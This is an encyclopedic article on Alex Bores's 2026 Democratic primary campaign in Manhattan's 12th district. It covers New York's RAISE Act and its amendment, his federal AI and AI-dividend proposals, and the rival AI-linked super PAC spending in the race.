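# Alex Bores's 2026 campaign for Congress in New York's 12th district and AI safety as an election issue

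## The seat, the candidates and New York's AI safety law

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, ran for the US House of Representatives in 2026 in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. He had co-written the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), a state law that sets safety duties for the largest AI developers, and he made AI regulation a main theme of his campaign. Groups with ties to competing AI companies paid for advertising on both sides. Outside groups spent $27 million on the race in all, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* (2026). Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, in the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026.

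### A seat that the primary decides

The 12th district covers Manhattan from roughly 14th Street to 110th Street, including the Upper West Side, the Upper East Side, Midtown and Chelsea. Democrats have a seven-to-one advantage there. Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* records that the sitting member, Jerry Nadler, beat his Republican opponent by 80% to 19% in 2024, and that the major forecasters rated the seat solid or safe for the Democrats in June 2026. *Mamdani allies Valdez, Avila Chevalier win House seats for New York* (Campbell, 2026) reported that Lasher won the November election.

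New York holds closed primaries, in which only voters registered with a party may vote in that party's contest. Republicans and independents therefore had no vote in the Democratic primary, which in practice decided who won the seat. The district is also among the oldest, wealthiest and best educated in the country. Any lessons from the race about AI as an election issue apply to registered Democrats in the middle of Manhattan, who are not representative of American voters at large.

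Nadler, who had served in the House since the 1992 election, announced on 2 September 2025 that he would not run again. He explained that he had seen worries about Joe Biden's health end the president's 2024 re-election campaign and thought it was time for someone younger. Safe seats rarely open up and their holders are hard to unseat, so local politicians quickly entered the race. In December 2025 The Cornell Daily Sun's *NY Assemblyman Alex Bores ’13, Architect of AI Regulation Bill, Mounts Run* counted ten candidates. Several, including the City Council member Erik Bottcher, withdrew well before the primary as the race grew more expensive.

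### Bores and his rivals

Bores was born in Manhattan in 1990, studied industrial and labour relations at Cornell University and later earned a master's in computer science at Georgia Tech. In 2014 he joined Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments and companies. He told The Cornell Daily Sun that he worked there on Medicare fraud and the opioid epidemic, and that he left in 2019 because of the company's contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal deportation agency. That account was disputed during the campaign. He then worked at smaller technology firms, including an AI start-up that used early transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. Voters on the East Side elected him to the Assembly in November 2022, and he took his seat in January 2023. His Assembly district includes Murray Hill, Sutton Place and the Upper East Side, according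 to PoliticsNY (2025). He describes himself as the first Democrat with a computer science degree to win office at any level in New York State.

Bores entered the congressional race in October 2025, citing the effect of fast-moving technology on American democracy, Donald Trump's closeness to technology executives, and his own three-month-old son. He gave a more tactical reason in an interview for Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety*. He argued that whoever won a district like this one would probably vote much as the other candidates would have, so a member makes a difference mainly by bringing expertise that Congress lacks. His expertise was in AI, and he thought Congress was about to repeat its mistake with social media, where it is trying to write rules 10 to 20 years late. AI thus came into the race partly because it set one candidate apart in a field that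 agreed on most things, and not only because of any demand from voters.

Eight names were on the ballot. Lasher, who represents part of the West Side, had been in the Assembly only since January 2025 but had spent most of his career in and around government, including as an aide to Nadler, Mayor Michael Bloomberg's chief lobbyist in the state capital, and Governor Kathy Hochul's policy director. He ran on that experience, and all three endorsed him, Nadler on 9 February 2026.

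Jack Schlossberg, a writer with a large social media following and a grandson of President John F. Kennedy, argued that the party had to win back young people who had stopped listening to conventional politicians. George Conway, a lawyer and once a prominent Republican, had co-founded the Lincoln Project, which campaigns against Trump, and ran on a promise to impeach him. The remaining four were Nina Schwalbe, a public health scientist; Laura Dunn, a civil rights lawyer; Chris Diep, a software engineer; and Patrick Timmins, a lawyer.

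Zohran Mamdani, the city's left-wing mayor, endorsed nobody (Strauss, 2026, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*). His neutrality kept the contest separate from the year's main fight among New York Democrats, in which three of his allies won House seats elsewhere in the city.

The two leading candidates had the same record on AI safety law. The New York State Assembly page for the RAISE Act lists Bores as the sponsor and Lasher as the first co-sponsor. A Democrat who liked the bill could comfortably vote for either man, so the result is a weak test of whether voters liked it.

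### What the legislature passed in June 2025

Bores wrote a first draft of the bill in August 2024 and sent it to all the major AI developers for comment. He told Tech Brew that he incorporated another round of their edits in December, published the bill in March 2025 and amended it in May and June. Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the state Senate, which passed it on 12 June, according to the legislative database Open States.

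The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covers frontier models, the most capable of their time. It defines them as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covers a smaller model that a developer trains on a frontier model or its outputs (distillation), if the computing costs more than $5 million. The duties fall on any "large developer", a company that has trained at least one of these models and has spent more than $100 million in total on computing for them. Universities doing academic research are exempt.

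The RAISE Act's scope depends on its definition of "critical harm", which is the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's model causes or materially enables. The harm must involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acts with no meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. If a human misuses the model, the developer is responsible for the harm only if its own activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could have prevented it. The definition covers catastrophes, which few voters have experienced. It excludes job losses, deepfakes and the effects of chatbots on children, though Bores had other bills for some of those.

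Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer had to write and implement a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's safeguards against critical harm, its protection of the model against thieves and hackers, and its tests, including whether the model could escape the developer's control. It also had to name the senior staff responsible. The developer had to publish the protocol with redactions and send copies to the state attorney general and the state's homeland security division. It also had to keep records of its tests, detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, while the model was in use and for five years afterward.

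The bill also prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

After release, the company had to review the protocol every year and report any safety incident to the state within 72 hours of learning of it. Incidents included the theft or escape of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), a critical failure of its controls, and behaviour that no user had requested. An event counted only if it gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. The attorney general could sue for up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. Private citizens could not sue. The law was to take effect 90 days after it was enacted.

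Bores called this "light-touch" regulation because companies would design their own safety plans and then follow them. That seems a fair description of most of the bill, but not of the ban on risky deployment, which would have let the attorney general ask a court to block a release that the company itself thought safe.

### How the law lost its strongest parts

The bill had already been narrowed once by then. The March 2025 version required each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report, and it protected employees who disclosed dangerous practices. For a first violation, it allowed fines of up to 5% of what the developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, and for later violations up to 15%. The June bill used flat amounts instead, which were lower for any developer that had spent more than $200 million.

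While the bill was pending, Bores stressed the importance of both the audits and the whistleblower protections in *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The bill had lost both by June, and the final law restored neither, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. The audits were most likely dropped because of a round of edits that developers sent in after March. Bores told Tech Brew about those edits but did not say there which ones he accepted or who wanted the audits removed.

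The governor made the larger change. The bill reached Hochul's desk on 9 December 2025, and that same week she proposed replacing its text with wording almost identical to SB 53, California's new AI safety law, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislators negotiated some of their provisions back in. Under an unusual New York procedure, the chapter amendment, a governor signs a bill on the understanding that the legislature will then pass agreed changes to it. Hochul signed the June text on 19 December with a memo that made her signature conditional on the changes, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The Senate passed the amendment 58 to 1 in January, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, and Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026. The amendment repeals the June text and replaces it with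 a new one.

| | Bill of March 2025 | Text of June 2025, signed in December | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $100 million in total training compute | The same | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Scale of harm | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | The same | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
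| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on deployment at unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger to life |
| Maximum fine (first violation, later ones) | 5% and 15% of training compute cost | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
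| Start | 90 days after becoming law | The same | 1 January 2027 |

The most important loss is the deployment ban. The new text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a large developer to publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes in detail how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Releasing a dangerous model is no longer a violation unless the company breaks its own framework or misleads the public about the risk. The definition of a reportable incident is also narrower. Theft of a model's weights now counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, whereas the June bill required a report whenever a theft showed that the risk had increased.

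Some of the changes made the law stricter. The harm threshold fell from 100 people to just over 50. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, a subject the June bill barely touched. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which the large developers pay for, will receive the reports and can write further rules. Smaller frontier developers must now also publish basic information about their models and report incidents, although the clause on fines names only the large ones. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days. "Weakened" therefore accurately describes the law's prohibitions and penalties, but less clearly its reporting rules.

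Hochul's stated reason was that the bill was too vague. She wrote in her memo that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The sponsors blamed lobbying. Gounardes wrote of pressure from "Big Tech and VC bullies", and Bores thought the industry's campaign against him was also a warning to the governor that she might be next, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. Venture capital firms and industry groups did lobby against the bill. But Hochul could have copied California either to make the rules clearer or to reduce industry opposition, so the text she chose doesn't establish her motive.

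### Federal preemption and outside money

The quarrel in New York reflected a national one over federal preemption, the principle that a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. When Bores entered the race, Congress had passed no general AI safety law, so there was no federal law to override the RAISE Act, and the dispute was over whether to create one. In July 2025 the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but the idea still had support. Technology companies argued that separate state laws would leave them with conflicting rules.

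Bores agreed with much of this. He told Tech Brew that a federal law would be best for many of these questions, and that he would count it a failure if the RAISE Act were still the only standard in five or ten years. But he objected to waiting for Congress, which by his figures passed 27 laws in 2023 while New York passed 774. He wanted states to try out rules that Congress could later adopt or discard. Both sides could therefore say they favoured a national standard, but they disagreed about what it should contain and whether states should be allowed to act in the meantime.

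The Trump administration sided more openly with the industry on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed New York's AI safety law. Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Only Congress could do that directly, so both camps had a reason to care who won seats there.

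Such interests can act on that concern through a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. It must report its spending for or against candidates, known as independent expenditures, to the Federal Election Commission. In November 2025, while the RAISE Act awaited Hochul's signature, the super PAC network Leading the Future announced that Bores would be its first target.

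## What Bores and his rivals proposed on AI

Bores released a plan for federal AI law in February 2026, with 43 points by his own count. Zeballos-Roig (2025) had already reported in *AI is coming for jobs. This Democrat wants universal basic income* that Bores wanted Congress to pass such rules in separate bills. Bores thought keeping deepfakes out of an election was a different problem from deciding how schools should use AI.

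### The federal plan

Much of the plan deals with harms people already encounter. According to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan*, Bores proposed age checks and parental consent for AI tools, safety requirements for chatbots, guidelines for AI in education, and a ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. He also proposed a national data privacy law and penalties for people who make and spread malicious deepfakes. Companies would have to report how AI was changing their workforces, and there would be tax incentives for training workers in new skills. The private sector would pay for the grid upgrades data centres need, to keep residents' electricity bills from rising.

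The RAISE Act covers none of this, because it deals only with catastrophes. Axios pointed out that Congress has failed for more than a decade to pass a national privacy law. Some of the proposals are also in tension, because checking people's ages generally means collecting more personal data, which a privacy law is supposed to limit. Bores answered a different concern, that privacy rules would make free services start charging. In the New York Editorial Board's *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (2026), he told a panel of journalists that about 20 states have privacy laws and that none of them had caused a service to shut down or charge more.

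Bores's proposals on frontier models, mainly independent safety testing, go further than anything New York enacted. Under New York's law, developers test their own models and tell the state how they do it. A yearly audit, the closest thing to an outside check, was dropped from the bill in 2025. Independent testing could be stronger than that audit because a tester can find dangers that a company's safety plan overlooked, while an auditor mainly checks whether the company followed the plan.

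The effect of this would depend on what happens when a model fails a test. The federal proposals Axios listed include no equivalent of the deployment ban that Hochul removed from the RAISE Act. Without such a ban, the pressure on a developer whose model failed would presumably come from publicity and lawsuits.

Bores also wanted mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents. New York's amended law requires a report on stolen model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. A federal duty to report security breaches would presumably cover the theft itself, when a government might still be able to respond. Finally, he proposed agreeing on standards with allied countries to prevent an AI arms race. No state could do that, because the US Constitution bars states from making treaties. These standards would not bind China, so it is unclear how much of a race they would prevent.

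Bores defended federal action partly by pointing to the risk of human extinction. He would not give the New York Editorial Board his own estimate, but he thought 10% was reasonable, which he cited as the median among AI researchers. He said the federal government should be acting on the risk if it is large enough to count in percentage points. He distanced himself somewhat from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. Bores described himself as a regular user of AI who hoped it would help people with autoimmune diseases, such as his mother.

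Bores had less to offer on driverless taxis, probably the AI question closest to daily life in Manhattan. He wanted Waymo to keep testing its cars but thought they weren't ready for New York, citing mainly a ride in Los Angeles that stopped for 10 or 12 minutes because of rain. One interviewer objected that a politician's experience as a customer is a strange basis for regulation. Bores mentioned a few ideas about displaced drivers and said nobody had solved the problem yet.

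### A federal minimum or a federal maximum

Leading the Future objected to regulating AI state by state. In an early advertisement, it warned that a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules would crush innovation (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). The group said it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, 2026). Bores replied that his platform was a national framework, so anyone who truly wanted one would be supporting him.

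That reply leaves out a disagreement about preemption. The New York Editorial Board asked Bores whether states should be able to pass stronger rules than the federal ones, and he answered "In most cases", depending on the specifics. So he wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could add to. A company that worries about 50 sets of rules wants federal law to be the maximum as well, because a minimum alone would still let rules differ from state to state. Bores had taken the same side before he entered the race. In May 2025 he and Gounardes called a Republican proposal in Congress to block state AI rules "deeply irresponsible" (Gounardes, 2025, *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*).

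### How the AI dividend would work

Bores told Zeballos-Roig in December 2025 that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would be part of the answer to AI's effect on work. By contrast, payments under the AI dividend he launched on 20 April 2026 would begin only if AI displaced American workers on a meaningful scale, according to the policy memo quoted in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*.

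Economic data would trigger the payments, so that politicians would not have to agree on them during a crisis. In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores named three possible triggers: a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work, a squeeze on wages in the affected industries, or a rapid AI-driven rise in productivity without matching growth in jobs. Once the data crossed the threshold, money would fund direct payments, retraining and education, and public oversight of AI.

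Bores proposed raising part of the money through a "modest tax" on commercial AI use, so that revenue would grow as companies adopted AI. Developers measure use in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and many already charge business customers by the token. Bores would also change how the tax code treats labour and capital. A company can write off what it spends on AI but pays extra tax when it hires someone, and he saw this as a subsidy for eliminating jobs. He would shrink the write-off where an AI investment leads to less work for people, and make hiring cheaper.

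As a third source of money, the federal government would receive warrants in the leading AI companies. A warrant is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, the strike price, until some later date. It is "out of the money" if the strike price is higher than the current share price, so nobody would want to use it yet.

Suppose, for example, that an AI company worth $500 billion has a billion shares trading at $500 each, and it gives the government warrants for 10 million shares at a strike price of $2,000. If the share price doubles to $1,000, the warrants are still useless, because the government could buy the same shares for half as much on the stock market. At $2,000, it would break even. If the price rises tenfold to $5,000, the government can pay $20 billion for shares worth $50 billion, a gain of $30 billion (ignoring the slight effect of the new shares on the price).

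That comes to a single payment of roughly $90 for each of about 340 million Americans. A dividend resembling a wage would require far larger stakes in several companies. Bores's article does not specify the size of the stakes, the strike price or the tax rate, so the dividend cannot be calculated.

In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much more demanding plan. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), the government would take a 50% stake in every company with at least $200 million in yearly AI revenue and pay Americans an annual dividend of 5% from the resulting fund. In the invented example, the government would immediately own $250 billion in shares, whether or not AI had replaced any workers. Bores's warrants would cost shareholders little unless the company became extremely successful.

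### Objections to the dividend

Mass displacement may never happen, but Bores argued that people buy fire insurance without expecting their house to burn down, and that AI executives themselves say they aim to replace all human labour. He also argued that the government had to act early, because it is much harder to demand a stake in a company that is already rich. That is a good argument for warrants, which are cheap to grant while a company's success is uncertain. It is less convincing for the token tax, which Congress could introduce later, although Bores expected the political opportunity for it to disappear too.

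A harder problem is that warrants pay off when AI companies do well, which may not be when workers do badly. If competition made AI very cheap, employers might replace many people while the developers earned only modest profits. The government would then hold worthless warrants just when it needed the money. The token tax would make up some of the lost revenue, since it depends on use rather than profit, but a low rate might not raise much.

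The triggers would also be difficult to apply. Labour force participation falls when a population ages or the economy is in recession, so officials would have to work out how much of any fall was due to AI. Shrinking the write-off would similarly require someone to show that a particular investment led to less work. The company reports in Bores's February plan would help, though companies would know that what they reported could affect their taxes. Wages are also deductible, so the bias he described comes more from payroll taxes than from the write-off.

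Some on the left thought Bores asked for too little. The New Republic called his New York law "comparatively weak" in an article on Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan who wanted public ownership and governance of AI. Others also supported a token tax. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a bill to create one, and Bill Gates suggested the idea too, according to TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*.

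### Lasher's record on AI

Micah Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act but did not build his campaign on it. His campaign's *Platform and Policies* had no section on AI in April 2026, although it covered most other issues, including scaffolding and helicopter noise. AI also did not come up when Saltonstall (2026) questioned him that month for *An Interview With the UWS Elected Official Running to Represent the UWS*. Asked what he would sponsor first in Congress, Lasher named a voting rights bill and a doubling of the minimum wage.

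When voters raised the subject, Lasher claimed to have the better record. At a fundraiser shortly before the primary, he presented himself as the only candidate who had consistently voted to regulate AI and had no backing from the big AI companies, according to his host's article in Dollars & Sense, *The AI Safety War in My Back Yard*. The article also cited a Politico report that Bores had often been the only Democrat to vote against Lasher's bills. The bills would have had the state study AI's effect on jobs, limited banks' use of AI in lending and employers' use of it in hiring, and protected health data. Bores mostly objected that they were too broad.

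This account comes second-hand from a Lasher supporter, and broad drafting can be a good reason to vote no. If accurate, it shows the clearest policy difference between the two men. Bores had written rules for rare catastrophes involving a handful of developers, and he was warier of rules for everyday uses of AI, which affect far more people. His federal plan narrowed the difference on paper by adding privacy and workplace measures.

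### The data centre moratorium

Whether Bores backed a moratorium on new data centres depends on the bill. The first would have imposed a three-year pause. BillTrack50 lists twelve sponsors for it, including Lasher but not Bores.

In May Bores told the New York Editorial Board about a different approach, in which the federal government would move AI companies to the front of the queue for permits and grid connections if they used a very high share of renewable energy, paid for their own upgrades and paid a premium to improve the rest of the grid. He reasoned that the companies have almost unlimited money and want speed, so they could pay for work that taxpayers and electricity customers would otherwise fund. He thought the policy had to be federal because companies could play states off against each other.

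He nevertheless co-sponsored a shorter moratorium, according to PRIA's *Enacts the responsible data center development act*. The bill combined five earlier ones, including the three-year pause, as Assemblymember Anna Kelles explained in a newsletter on the New York State Assembly website (2026). It would stop new permits for one year for data centres with a peak load above 20 megawatts. It also includes environmental assessments, new electricity and water rates and labour protections, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. Bores's co-sponsorship suggests that he accepted a one-year pause, but not necessarily that he was keen on it, since the bill has many other parts.

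Both houses passed the bill on 4 June, the Assembly by 102 votes to 39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) reported that Hochul imposed a moratorium by executive order in July while continuing to negotiate with legislators.

### The PIX11 debate

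On the evening of 4 June, Bores, Lasher, Schlossberg and Conway debated on the local television channel PIX11. Bores was the main target, according to *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway's ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated* (Izaguirre, 2026). Lasher went first and suggested that Bores would be beholden to the technology interests paying to elect him. Schlossberg then called Bores's proposed rules "a dream come true" for the industry and argued that they would give it too much power.

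The charge has some merit as a description of New York's RAISE Act, since developers write their own safety frameworks and, Bores told Tech Brew, edited drafts of the bill. But the investors behind Leading the Future did not welcome the law. The charge fits Bores's federal plan less well. Independent testing would mean that developers no longer had the only say on whether their models were safe, and the token tax and warrants would cost them or their shareholders money.

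Bores made none of these points in the reply that Izaguirre reported. "With friends like these, who needs Republicans?" he asked, and he accused his opponents of repeating Trump's disinformation. Conway regretted that the Democrats had formed "a triangular firing squad". He was commenting on the quarrel's tone and took no side on AI policy. Of the exchanges about AI in that report, only Schlossberg's concerned what the rules should be, and no one answered it on the merits.

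### What else the candidates ran on

Bores and Lasher had few policy disagreements on other subjects either. The New York Editorial Board asked Bores what, besides his expertise in AI, set him apart from Lasher. He mentioned the 32 bills he had passed against Lasher's seven, his years in the private sector, his former top secret security clearance and his success in winning Republican votes. He did not name an issue on which the two would vote differently in Congress.

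He added that he was the only candidate whom Trump's biggest donors were spending millions to defeat. This made AI regulation a test of who would stand up to Trump, which all the leading candidates were promising to do. Linking the two was probably good politics in this district, but it makes it hard to tell whether a voter who liked the message cared about AI policy or about Trump.

Lasher put opposition to Trump first in his platform, promising to obstruct Republicans with every procedural tool in the House, hold aggressive oversight hearings and abolish Immigration and Customs Enforcement. But he told voters that fighting Trump was not enough and that Democrats had to improve people's lives quickly, as Walsh reported in *In the Race to Succeed Nadler*, so he also ran on housing, child care and universal health care. Bores had detailed housing proposals too, such as letting New York use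 the federal allowance for tax-exempt bonds that other states leave unused. He also connected AI with affordability, insisting that data centres should not raise household electricity bills.

Israel was also an issue in the district, which one of the interviewers called the most Jewish in the country. Bores said American aid should continue under the human rights conditions that apply to every country, and he was wary of bills that single out one country. He opposed Israeli settlements in the West Bank and supported Nadler's bill to restore sanctions on violent settlers.

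Nichols (2026), in *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*, described the primary as several referendums at once. Lasher's supporters could treat it as a vote on continuing Nadler's kind of work, Conway's as a vote on the rule of law and Schwalbe's as a vote on public health, while Schlossberg's candidacy tested the appeal of the Kennedy name. Nichols judged that the fight over Bores had attracted more attention than any of these. Bores said in May that, since he entered the race, his opponents' spending had turned it into a contest over whether anyone could try to regulate AI at all.

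## Who paid for the advertising and what it said

In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and other technology investors launched Leading the Future with $100 million. Early backers included OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna and the AI search company Perplexity, according to Bloomberg's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025). They planned to fight AI rules they thought unnecessary and to support friendly candidates in both parties.

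On 17 November the group's two leaders named Bores as their first target. They are Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, and Josh Vlasto, who once worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025) reported that they repeated their call for a single national framework and argued that state laws like the RAISE Act would slow American companies and let China win the race for AI. Bores replied by citing his technical training, two patents and nearly a decade in the industry. He said the group was "telling on" itself if it feared regulators who understood the business. He asked his followers for donations the same morning.

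Vlasto had also advised Fairshake, a super PAC that represents the cryptocurrency industry. That industry spent over $130 million on the 2024 elections and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. Congress has since been much friendlier to crypto, and Leading the Future hoped to repeat that success.

### Two networks and their donors

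A super PAC must name its donors, so the main sources of Leading the Future's money are public. By June 2026, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $25 million each and the Brockmans $25 million between them, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The group funds two affiliates, Think Big, which works on Democratic races, and American Mission, which works on Republican ones. According to federal filings cited in Transformer's *Think Big*, Leading the Future provided all but $500,000 of Think Big's $25 million, and the investor Ron Conway gave the rest.

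Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set up the opposing network in late 2025. Public First Action, the network's central group, is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which can campaign on issues and give money to super PACs without naming its donors. It works with three super PACs, and Jobs and Democracy is the one that supports Democrats.

Jobs and Democracy had raised $20.7 million by the end of September 2026, $15.4 million of it from Public First Action, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. The public therefore cannot tell who originally gave about three-quarters of the money. This was awkward for Carson's side, which wants AI companies to be more open, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised the network for it. Leading the Future also funds Build American AI, a nonprofit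 that keeps its donors private, but does not use it to pay for super PACs.

Reporters often described the network as Anthropic's. The company gave Public First Action $20 million on 12 February 2026 but barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections. Bloomberg's headline that day, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), was therefore wrong. Neither Anthropic nor the group disclosed the restriction until Transformer asked, for *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, whether the gift complied with a ban on political contributions by government contractors. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, after the primary, and said that neither gift could be used to influence a federal, state or local election (Anthropic, 2026).

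Anthropic's corporate money did not pay for advertisements supporting Bores, but it may have helped indirectly. Tax rules prevent a 501(c)(4) from making election work its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that such work must be less than half of its spending. Each dollar Anthropic gives for public education therefore lets the group spend almost a dollar of other donors' money on campaigns. The network probably also looked stronger than it was because people believed a rich company was backing it.

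Some money from Anthropic's staff did reach the race. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to Public First, the network's bipartisan super PAC, which passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy in the same quarter.

### How the totals grew

Think Big spent nearly $120,000 on its first advertisement against Bores in December 2025 and $326,000 on a second in January, City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) reported. Its total spending reached $1.2 million on 14 February, according to Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), and passed $2.4 million by 9 April, according to Sludge's *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (2026). By 10 June, Think Big had reported $6.5 million.

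On that date the two sides were roughly level. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) put its spending for Bores at $3.9 million. You Can Push Back, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen launched, had spent another $1.9 million, and a smaller group called Dream NYC had spent about $600,000. Jobs and Democracy spent at least $9 million more in the last two weeks. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* lists the PAC's mid-June purchases: television and digital advertisements, newspaper pages, and a $3,330 billboard on a truck.

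| Group | Amount | Purpose | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | $8.16 million | Against Bores | Transformer |
| Jobs and Democracy | About $13 million, or $15.03 million in a later count | For Bores | NOTUS; Transformer |
| All AI-linked groups supporting Bores, including Jobs and Democracy | About $19 million | For Bores | Rogelberg |
| Super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg | About $10 million | For Lasher | NOTUS |

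The $13 million figure for Jobs and Democracy comes from NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, and the $15 million figure from Transformer's tracker on 1 December. The higher figure is probably closer. If Larsen spent the $3.5 million he had pledged, that amount, the known spending of the smaller groups and $15 million add up to just over $19 million, which matches the published figure for all of Bores's AI-linked supporters. With $13 million instead, the total is about $2 million short.

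Totals for the whole race vary partly because reporters took them on different days and counted different groups. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* cited Politico's count of $18 million for Bores and put the spending against him at $8 million, for a total of $26 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reported $19 million for him and $8 million against him. A national radio report carried by WYSU (2026) put AI and technology groups' spending above $29 million. None of these totals includes the Bloomberg-backed group, although some outlets presented $27 million as all the outside money in the race. Adding that group's spending brings the total to between $36 million and $39 million. A total above $40 million would probably have to include the candidates' own campaign spending.

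Bores complained of more spending against him than had yet occurred. On 16 June The Nation's *Alex Bores* listed an article by him with a headline about Silicon Valley spending $10 million against his campaign. He said the donors had pledged that amount at the start, but Think Big never spent that much. By primary day the groups supporting him had spent more than twice as much as the one opposing him.

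Each network, however, treated Bores as a special case. Think Big devoted 43% of its election-cycle spending to opposing him. He was the only candidate it opposed, and it spent no more than $1.43 million supporting any other candidate. Jobs and Democracy put 81% of its spending into his race.

### An advertisement about Palantir

Think Big's first advertisement criticised Bores for wanting to regulate AI state by state, according to Gold in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. American Mission's advertisement for a Texas Republican, released at the same time, promoted him as a "Trump conservative" and did not mention AI directly.

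The second advertisement against Bores, in January, attacked him over his old job at Palantir, which had a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Think Big claimed he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE, enabling ICE, and powering their deportations". Voters also saw the line "ICE is powered by Bores's tech", according to Developments Today's *The Campaign Against a Former Employee*. Most of the candidates wanted to abolish ICE, so being accused of helping it was far more damaging in Manhattan than being accused of regulating AI companies.

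Bores denied working on the ICE contract. City & State (2026) reported that he started at Palantir as a data scientist and was one of a few people leading its federal government work by the time he left. His contracts were with other agencies, including the Justice Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs. He said that he had refused to add immigration work to a Justice Department contract, had objected to the ICE work internally, and had quit when Palantir decided to renew the ICE contract without safeguards he recommended. A 2018 patent in his name does not settle whether he worked on the ICE contract. His campaign said that the patented software was for reading banks' loan records and that ICE had not used it.

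Palantir held the ICE contract while Bores worked there, and the controversy over it began well before he left. These facts support the charge that he stayed for some time at a company doing work he now condemns, but they do not show that he built or sold anything for ICE, which the advertisement accused him of doing.

On 13 February, Bloomberg's *NY Congressional Candidate Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim* (2026) brought further scrutiny to his reason for leaving. A claim against him would not by itself establish why he left, since he could have had more than one reason.

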